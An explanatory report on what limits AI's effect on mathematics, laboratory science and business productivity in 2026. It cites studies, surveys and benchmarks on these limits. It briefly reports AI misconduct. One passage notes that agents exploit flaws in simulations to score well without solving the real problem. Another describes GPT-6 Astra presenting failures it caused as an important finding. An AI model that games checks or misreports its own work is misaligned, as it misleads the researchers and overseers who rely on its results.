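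In the same month as the 3SUM result, Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which had looked like a stronger barrier in the same field. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of values. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists how well people understand the proof as "some parts".

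How much this limits impact depends on who has to use the result. Williams expects mathematicians to study the Riemann proof for months, and thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. If new uses have to wait for that study, human understanding limits how quickly they come. But Alpöge and Claude got from OpenAI's October result to the Riemann hypothesis in only six weeks, so mathematicians who work with strong models may be able to build on results that nobody has yet fully understood.

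Journals and conferences, however, still depend on experts' reading time. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that submissions to paper archives doubled in some areas in less than a year, and that the value of the extra work was difficult to measure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had recently drawn about 800 submissions, but the public list for its 2027 edition had 1,665 by November 2026.

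*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC therefore allows each author to submit at most five papers and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. The rules limit the reviewers' workload and try to ensure that at least one person understands each paper they review, even if a computer has already verified the proof.

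Hiring committees face a similar problem, because a long list of theorems is no longer good evidence of a mathematician's ability. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

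Automatic checking is also less complete than the Riemann case might suggest. Only 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, so experts have to check the rest by reading the arguments. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though repairs are normal in research mathematics.

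Access to the models also matters. AI companies' internal models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the new algorithms for 3SUM and 3-SAT, and outside mathematicians could not use those models. The companies therefore decide which problems the strongest systems work on, and in cryptography they have also restricted access to some of what their models found. This control affects the direction of mathematical progress more clearly than it slows it, since the companies have put enormous resources into mathematics.

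Some problems remain unsolved even when access is good. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit. The equations are public and no one needs permission to study them, so the remaining obstacles are the difficulty of the question and the computing power that a search needs.

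### Easy access or easy training?

Mathematics and software have few access limits, but they are also the fields where AI companies can train models most easily. A company can have a model attempt thousands of problems, use a program to mark the answers, and adjust the model so that successful approaches become more likely. While working on a problem, a model can also try many approaches and discard those that fail the check. Both methods work much less well when marking an answer takes a committee of specialists or a five-year trial.

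AI may therefore have achieved so much in mathematics because it faces few barriers to access there, or because its training has made it unusually good at mathematics. If access is the main reason, a hospital that opened its records and laboratories to an agent could expect progress like that of 2026 in mathematics. The hospital might see less progress if the main reason is training, because the agent would have had much less practice on medical problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

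People who study AI disagree about how far skill in mathematics carries over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Williams considers the possibility that such intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky's claim covers only work that someone can test, so neither view implies that wider access alone would bring similar results to every field.

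Work that is open but hard to check can help separate the explanations. Philosophers and literary historians need no laboratory, and many of their sources are public, but no program can tell whether an interpretation is right. If AI agents transformed those subjects as quickly as mathematics, automatic checking would look less important. Mathematicians also do some work that is hard to check when they choose questions and explain ideas. When Schwartz let Claude look for problems in other fields, specialists found most of the results correct but not very interesting. Claude could read the same papers for both tasks, so access to published work doesn't easily explain why it was so much better at finding solutions than at judging what was interesting. This favours the training explanation, though specialists' unwritten knowledge may account for part of the gap.

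The opposite case is work that is private but easy to check, such as a company's internal software with a thorough set of tests. Researchers could give one model similar programming tasks in public and private projects, then give it access to the private files and instructions in stages. If its results on private code caught up with those on public code, limited access would explain the original gap. If they still lagged with full access and equally good tests, the model would probably lack some skill that public code had not taught it.

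In mathematics, researchers can already measure the effects of ability and access separately. They can measure the effect of ability by running successive models on a fixed list of problems, such as Epoch AI's 50, and the effect of access by adding or removing unpublished notes, as Vassilevska Williams did. But both experiments use the kind of problems that models have been trained on, so they can't show how an agent with full access would do in a field where it has had little such training. To find that out, researchers would have to give an agent everything it needed in such a field and have specialists judge its work without knowing who did it. The trial would be slow and expensive because computers couldn't check the answers.

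## What holds AI back in sciences that need experiments and data?

When an AI agent proposes a drug, somebody has to make the compound and test it, whereas a computer can check a proof that the agent proposes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where programs can generate and score huge numbers of answers at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, a drug may fail in mice because the idea behind it was wrong, because the dose was too low, or because mice differ from people.

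Slow experiments hold AI back in two ways. An agent with a good idea has to wait to find out whether the idea is right. The company that trains the agent also has fewer answers known to be right or wrong to train it on, which can limit the agent's ability later.

In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use AI. All three sell AI to scientists, so they benefit if readers conclude that AI makes research faster.

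### Three studies by AI companies

In a Google study published in September, Codreanu and colleagues sorted about 15 million exchanges with the company's Gemini models by scientific task. They also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, such as those that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, and surveyed 637 scientists, whom they found through online panels. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these panels may contain too many frequent AI users.

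Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff led the study, which Anthropic published in early November. A language model labelled each research session with a scientific field and one of 7,262 tasks, so that nobody had to read the scientists' work. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, the model got the field right 83 percent of the time and the task 69 percent, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026). The study's results for broad fields are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks.

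For OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

| Study | Records of use | Survey | Some of the survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September | About 15 million Gemini exchanges | 637 scientists | Saved nearly 7 hours a week; 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses |
| Anthropic, November | 207,049 research sessions with Claude and Claude Code | 528 researchers | About 40% expect AI to carry out whole projects independently by 2030 |
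| OpenAI, November | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 of those scientists | Worked about 1.9 times as fast; about 45% said that checking answers limits AI's value |

Although seven hours is less than a fifth of a 40-hour week, Google's figure of seven hours saved per week is consistent with OpenAI's figure of a 1.9-times speedup if the speedup applies only to research. The task data behind Anthropic's study suggest that researchers spend about 63 percent of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work that isn't research. That leaves just under 15 hours a week for research, and doing it 1.9 times as fast saves about seven hours.

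The two figures are therefore compatible, but both are estimates by people who chose to use AI. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. None of the three companies measured whether scientists discovered more.

Usage records are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In Anthropic's data, collecting data takes 28.6 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of sessions. Generating ideas takes 7.1 percent of research time and accounts for 4.2 percent of sessions with Claude and 2.1 percent with Claude Code. The researchers in Anthropic's survey ranked these two activities as the most important, but they use AI much more for analysing data and writing.

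Sixty-eight percent of OpenAI's users used ChatGPT to explore or refine an idea. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that the scientist supplied a specific question in about 35 percent of these messages and an idea to improve in 36 percent. Only 23 percent asked ChatGPT to propose a question. People still choose most of the problems, but this may be because they enjoy it or don't trust the model to choose good ones, rather than because the model lacks access to problems.

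### Anthropic's scenarios for different fields

Anthropic also estimated how much more research each field could produce with the same budget. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) explains the method. A language model compared pairs of research tasks and judged which one AI could do more easily. These comparisons gave each task a score, much as games give chess players their ratings. The survey used a five-step scale for AI's role, from no use to full automation, and Anthropic treated the steps as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the human hours. It then matched the steps to tasks by score.

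On this basis, today's AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of the hours researchers spend on a new study, with a median of 38 percent. Anthropic assumed that 0.2 hours of an AI agent's time, at $30 an hour, saves an hour of a researcher's time, worth $95. Tasks that AI takes over completely therefore cost about a sixteenth as much as before ($6 instead of $95), so the largest gain in any scenario is about 16 times. As in Jones's earlier model, progress at these tasks only partly makes up for slow progress at the others.

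| Field | Today's AI, adopted everywhere | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |
| Art | 1.35 times | 15–16 times |

In an intermediate scenario where AI does 75 percent of the non-physical work, research speeds up about eightfold in computer science, about sixfold in economics, and two- or threefold in laboratory and medical fields. Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

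Research in art and chemistry gains about equally little from today's AI. In art, the main limit is AI's ability, since the research involves hardly any physical work. If AI became perfect at everything done on a computer, art would catch up with statistics, but chemistry would stay far behind. Chemists spend roughly 40 percent of their research hours on physical work, which Anthropic assumes people will go on doing.

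The low figure for art, where no program can mark an interpretation, fits the view that AI has done so well in mathematics partly because of easy training as well as easy access. The correlations across all tasks support this view too. AI's ability score correlated more strongly with a task's suitability for training on automatically marked answers (0.78) than with whether the task was purely mental (0.69). However, language models produced the ability scores and helped to build the task data, so the 0.78 correlation may partly reflect the models' biases about AI.

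In Jones's formula, with θ at −1 and physical tasks at 40 percent of spending, making everything else sixteen times cheaper speeds up research 3.3 times, close to Anthropic's figure for chemistry. Halving the cost of physical work would then raise the speedup to 5.3 times, while halving the price of AI again would raise it only to 3.9. In a field with no physical work, halving the price of AI again would double the speedup from 16 to about 32 times.

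The real multiple for laboratory sciences may be lower than 3.3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the scenarios don't fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of hypotheses. If equipment and materials took a third of the budget and AI made them no cheaper, the multiple would fall to about 2.

### Experiments

Materials scientists already have far more predictions than they can test. Computers have predicted millions of new crystal structures, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. To confirm one, researchers have to run demanding calculations, make the material (sometimes from scarce elements) and measure its properties. In particle physics, testing a new theory may require time at the Large Hadron Collider or another huge machine that took years to build.

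Some tests become much cheaper, so a step that holds up research in one decade may be routine in the next. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

In a Google survey that Codreanu discussed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Nearly a quarter of respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named experiments or data collection as their main constraint. Most scientists, even in those fields, therefore had a different main constraint.

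A growing backlog of hypotheses is also weak evidence of lost discoveries. If AI adds a hundred poor ideas to a laboratory's list, the laboratory loses nothing by leaving them untested. Google did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, since the scientists bothered to put them in the queue. A better test would be to run experiments on a random sample from the backlog and compare the success rate with that of the ideas the laboratory had chosen to test.

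Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Among those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saving this way. The burden was greatest in health and life sciences, where checking a prediction can require running the experiment itself. A more accurate model would reduce the time spent correcting mistakes, but researchers would still have to run the experiment whenever they or a regulator needed direct evidence.

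Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which AI agents and people trade scarce resources such as laboratory access. A market might direct experiments towards better ideas, but it wouldn't immediately create more laboratories. It could also favour ideas with rich backers, so Tomašev and colleagues want policies to fund research that benefits the public.

### Patients and clinical trials

The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug that US regulators approve has roughly doubled every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because it contrasts with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Costs rose even as computers got better at designing drugs and machines got faster at screening them. Tomašev and colleagues attribute much of the increase to clinical trials, because recruiting and monitoring patients and employing administrative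 staff all became more expensive.

Another cause is that each new drug has to improve on a growing number of existing ones. Costs might therefore have risen faster without better design, but Eroom's law still shows that large improvements early in drug development can fail to lower the total cost.

Trials also need volunteers, and many finish late or stop early because too few people join or stay. AI might help find suitable patients, but it can do less about the distance between a patient's home and the nearest research site, or about communities that distrust medical research. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI could make recruitment harder by designing drugs for narrower groups of patients, leaving fewer candidates for each trial.

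Trials of narrower groups can also be smaller. Suppose a drug helps one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. In a trial that includes everyone, the average benefit is a fifth as large as in a trial of only the patients who benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the broad trial needs 25 times as many. If the narrow trial needs 200 people, the broad one needs 5,000. Doctors would have to screen about 1,000 patients to find those 200, which is still far fewer than 5,000.

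This saving depends on a reliable test for which patients will benefit. It also disappears when doctors can't find 200 such patients, or when a regulator wants evidence about a wider range of patients. Better predictions can therefore make trials for common diseases easier, but some rare diseases still have too few patients for an ordinary trial.

### Closed data and missing measurements

An agent that can't run an experiment might look for the answer in existing data. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project of MICDE, a research institute at the University of Michigan, collects problems that might suit this approach. It includes problems that need only reasoning or a large search with a trusted computer model, and leaves out those that need new measurements. Its organisers hypothesise that a meaningful fraction of important unsolved problems need no new measurements, but they are still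 collecting the examples that would test this.

Existing data can mislead about causes. If health records show that people who took a drug lived longer, the drug may have worked, or doctors may have prescribed it mainly to healthier patients. Even a capable agent can't adjust for unrecorded differences between patients in the same way it can for recorded ones, which is the main reason medical researchers assign treatments at random.

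Simulations let an agent change one thing at a time, but they only approximate the physical world. AI agents are also good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, not to replace it.

Other useful data exist but are not openly available. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that data agreements between universities and approvals to use protected genetic records can take many months. Laboratories also keep most of their failed experiments private, much like Akmal's unpublished notes on 3SUM, although these results could stop an agent from repeating a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in scientific data that would include failed experiments.

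AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, benefited from unusually good data. 经济日报's *活力中国调研行* (2026) reports that specialists at a protein research facility in Shanghai think AlphaFold's breakthrough depended on structures that experimenters had gathered over many years in the Protein Data Bank. The specialists also point out that proteins move, so experimenters still have work to do after a structure is predicted.

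AlphaFold could reduce laboratory work by making some experiments unnecessary, or increase it by suggesting new ones. To tell which effect is larger, researchers could count experiments on proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently and on those it predicts poorly, before and after its release. If prediction mainly replaces experiments, laboratories should have shifted away from the proteins it predicts confidently. The count would have to separate experiments that determine a protein's shape from those that use the shape to study something else, because one kind could fall while the other rose.

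Good data may also influence what scientists study. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. According to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026), they used a language model to identify almost 310,000 papers whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not.

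Evans and colleagues compared the subjects of 10,000 papers, half of which used AI. The AI papers covered an almost 5 percent narrower range of topics and were more tightly clustered. The researchers think AI draws science towards questions with plenty of data and away from more basic ones.

Part of the result may arise simply because scientists use AI where they already have data. Those who adopted AI may also have been more productive beforehand. The comparison used equal numbers of AI and other papers, so a 5 percent narrower range doesn't mean that science as a whole covered less ground. If AI lets people write many more papers, the total range could still grow. All the papers predate the agents of 2026, which can search more widely than the specialised tools of earlier decades.

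Google's survey gives some support to the idea that AI changes what people work on. About half of the scientists reported that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also thought it had made research in their field broader and more ambitious. In Codreanu's explanation, AI makes it easier to find ideas from other fields, but scientists are still drawn to projects that are likely to succeed when choosing what to do next.

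As a remedy, Evans and colleagues propose AI that helps gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's work on AI in science helps explain why this matters more in some subjects. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where researchers have few anomalies, meaning observations that existing theories can't explain. A physicist who needs a new observation may gain little from another analysis of old measurements.

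### Funding, approval and review

Scientists also spend a long time waiting for other people's decisions. Blekhman reports that a successful grant application in biomedical research takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Research on people or animals needs ethical approval, and work with dangerous germs needs safety approval. After the research is done, journals may take months just to find reviewers.

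Blekhman argues that AI improves almost none of this. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent. The calculation is correct, but AI helps with more than those two tasks. Analysing data, writing and generating ideas together take about half of research hours, according to Anthropic's data.

The two figures also measure different things, since Blekhman describes how long a project takes from start to finish and Anthropic counts hours of work. Breeding mice with the right genes may take many months but only a few hours of work a week, leaving researchers free for other work. A laboratory running several projects could therefore produce more results each year even if each project took as long as before.

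Waiting for a grant mostly delays experiments, while the size of the grant limits how many a laboratory can run. Faster funding decisions would bring results sooner, but a laboratory would need a larger budget or cheaper experiments to produce more of them.

AI could speed up some decisions if institutions allowed it. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban this. Journals have reasons for caution, including the risk that a model misses a serious error. But where a model can review competently, a journal's rule against using it limits access in a way that a better model wouldn't fix.

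### Better predictions and automated laboratories

Better predictions are already reducing the number of experiments needed in at least one field, protein design. The proteins Claude designed that Anthropic tested in August 2026 worked roughly twice as often as is typical, so the model's ability partly made up for limited testing.

However, those designs only had to attach to a target. A protein can attach perfectly and still be toxic or have no effect on the disease, so success at this step doesn't show that Claude can predict toxicity or effectiveness equally well. Predictions save the most money when they replace the most expensive tests, which in drug development are often trials in patients.

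Another system, Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, went from reading the literature to identifying a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It did in hours the reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. A commenter on Blekhman's essay noticed that the laboratory did not run exactly the experiment Robin had proposed. The proposal called for fresh eye cells and material from light-sensitive cells, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get.

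The same reader suggested checking an AI system's ranking of candidates by testing a few that it ranked low along with those it ranked highest. If the top-ranked candidates don't succeed more often, the ranking isn't saving any experiments.

Companies are also making experiments faster. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the system's six parts, which also include making compounds quickly and testing them in cells and mice. The company got its protocols approved in advance and keeps vets on standby.

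AI and a reorganised laboratory each add to the other's effect, which Blekhman underrates in concluding that the speed came from the reorganisation, not from AI. Suppose that designing a drug takes three weeks and testing it takes another three. If AI cuts the design to an hour, each round still takes three weeks. If a reorganised laboratory cuts testing to a day but people still design the drug, a round takes 22 days. Either change alone roughly halves the time, but both together cut it to about a day, or about a fortieth of the original.

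Most laboratories can't easily copy Capable, partly because their instruments don't work together. A standard that Anthropic developed with the Janelia research campus lets agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) estimates that connecting such equipment would take hours or minutes instead of the usual weeks or months. This would remove a barrier to deployment access, but faster setup doesn't necessarily mean faster results. The first outside laboratories were only beginning to try the standard in August 2026.

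James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for most researchers. Money and better robots could ease both problems. They would help less with studies of ageing and slow diseases, because some of those experiments give no useful results until the mice have grown old.

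## Why have firms gained less than AI test scores suggest?

Few companies have to wait for slow experiments, such as studies of ageing in mice. Insurers, banks and retailers do much of their work on computers and already own most of the records it needs, so such delays can't explain why AI has changed their results so little. Their AI agents may lack permission to use those records or act on them, or may make too many mistakes to work without close supervision, even if they score well on tests.

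### What the statistics measure

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. In the overall figure, every business has equal weight regardless of size, and a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs hundreds of agents. Estimates differ depending on the survey questions and the sizes of firm covered. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), put the US rate at 36 percent as early as mid-2025.

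Gallup surveys workers instead of firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

The evidence on profit is weaker because it depends on managers' guesses about what would have happened without AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an international survey, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. That share includes companies with any effect, however small, so it would stay the same even if the effect doubled in every one of them.

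Company accounts avoid the guesswork but can miss savings that firms pass on to customers. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI had brought these companies no financial payoff. But if competing firms all cut their costs, they may have to lower their prices, and margins would stay flat.

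Output per hour should eventually reflect such savings, whoever gets them. It rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. But this figure covers nearly the whole private economy, so AI could have a real effect that is too small to see. If each daily AI user got 5 percent more done and nobody else gained anything, output per hour would end up 0.8 percent higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add less than 0.3 of a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

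### Missing records, permissions and redesigned work

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. In one GDPval task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to write a quote for a customer. It gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and it has to look up some international standards on the web. At a real manufacturer, the prices might be in three different systems, and the customer's usual discount might be known only to a colleague.

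*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. It grades each company's most advanced everyday use from level 0, where employees use AI tools on their own initiative, to level 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that help people write or understand code. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited jobs such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, where people direct several agents that pass work to one another. Four of the 12 were experimenting with more advanced agents than those they used every day.

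Missing information was a major obstacle for these companies. Knowledge about a product was scattered across code, requirements and regulations that different teams maintained. The models' training data included little about the companies' private programming languages and hardware. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, "since the agents do not have all the information." The companies also struggled with unpredictable output, because automatic tests could catch some faults but couldn't show that the code did what its developers intended.

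Confidentiality rules kept some data on company premises, so companies often used a smaller local model that was less capable than those in the cloud. Anyone who tested such a company's agents would find them weak, but this weakness would come from restricted access to data. The company could improve its agents without any advance in AI by letting a better model read that data.

Better access did help some of the companies. One, in a safety-regulated industry, improved its agents' searches across several sources by recording how the sources were connected. The company at level 3 kept its information on a single cloud platform and had few old systems to work around, but people still had to check whether the output made sense. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited through professional networks and relied on what participants told them, so the interviews show how these obstacles work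 but not how common they are.

Agents also need tools for reading files, sending messages and changing records. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads. Over the same period, tools that let an agent change things, rather than just read or analyse them, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use. This growth came mainly from general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

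Differences in access could explain the concentration in software, since offices outside IT had few tools made for them. Differences in ability could also explain it, because models are unusually good at programming, and programmers may have built tools for themselves first. Stein could count downloads but not how often agents used the tools, and the catalogue leaves out tools that companies keep private.

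Missing connections between agents and software are probably becoming less important. An agent that can operate a browser doesn't need a separate tool for every program an employee uses, though someone still has to give it a password. AI has also made tools easier to build. The share of new tool packages built with AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026.

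Even with tools and passwords, an agent may speed up one step of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Other executives thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Consultants have a reason to favour this diagnosis because they earn money from such redesigns. But Anthropic, in its stock market listing documents, has also named resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

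### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Factory electrification is the usual precedent for a technology whose larger gains came only after workplaces were redesigned. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove each machine by belt. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. At first, many manufacturers just replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they put a motor on each machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

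Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, partly because manufacturers had little to gain from abandoning buildings and shafts that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing sped up sharply in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David attributed about half of the acceleration to electrification.

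Official statistics can miss progress while a company reorganises. Suppose a company of 100 people makes 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI agents, so output falls to 90 units and measured output per hour drops by 10 percent. The company has also produced new procedures and trained its staff, but national accounts mostly don't count these as output. The next year all 100 people go back to making units, and the company makes 120. Measured productivity rises by a third in that year, although it is only a fifth higher than before the reorganisation.

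Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs. Counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software, they estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed.

Some direct evidence of a dip comes from US manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and co-authors found that adoption reduced productivity and profitability in the short run. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, at least among those that survived.

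The J-curve shows that large gains can follow disappointing statistics, but it doesn't show that they will. A company that spends a year on a useless reorganisation has the same dip in productivity. At a private dinner that Peck attended, one participant described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. The money may have paid for new ways of working or for nothing, and output per hour would look the same for now in either case.

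AI has spread faster than electric motors did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years a quarter of US businesses and about half of employees were using AI at least occasionally. Firms can rent it through computers they already own, without constructing new buildings. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of using AI models has been falling by about 90 percent a year, faster than computing costs fell in the PC era or bandwidth costs fell in the dotcom boom.

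However, the adoption figures for motors and AI are not comparable. The 5 percent figure for motors is the share of factory power they supplied, while the Census figure includes businesses that hardly depend on AI. Opening a chatbot account is also more like buying a motor than rebuilding the factory. If rebuilding takes up most of the time before firms see gains, fast adoption brings those gains only a little sooner.

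### Mistakes that remain when access is good

Some tests give models the information and tools that a job needs, so mistakes are more likely to come from a lack of ability. Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in a round published in October 2026. Graders used the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant Epoch could safely automate the task.

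Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

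*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round of tests in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

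More access would probably not have prevented the worst of these mistakes, because GPT-6 Astra had set the text limit itself and could see which runs had failed. Some of the shortfall may still come from things Epoch's staff know but have never written down, such as which findings their readers care about. Epoch also has high standards because its main work is publishing research, and another firm might accept the same work as an internal memo.

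A model that usually succeeds can fail on an easy task. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

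Small, unrelated errors would produce most of that drop. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. For the same reason, an agent's success rate falls much further over a long task in which any mistake spoils the result.

| Success at each step | Whole task, 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
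| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real agents do better than the table suggests when they notice and correct their mistakes. Models also fail at simple things less often than the exam suggests, because its designers started from questions that some model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were on questions about images, which matter more to an agent that operates a screen than to one that reads a database. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He thinks its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, and are now harder to describe.

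### When caution looks like slowness

In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and co-authors, 68 percent of agents in everyday use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the practitioners restricted their agents deliberately and named reliability as their greatest challenge. The short runs therefore seem to reflect unreliable agents more than institutions holding back capable ones.

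Ritchie and colleagues argue that the restrictions reflected real limits in the agents' ability. Their evidence comes from a simulated online shop in which agents had the customer records, product catalogue and tools they needed. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of 150 customer-service tasks. In one task, GPT-5 had to find messages that were really about returns. It read one from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but didn't recognise it as a return. Current models are much better, so the result explains the restrictions of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

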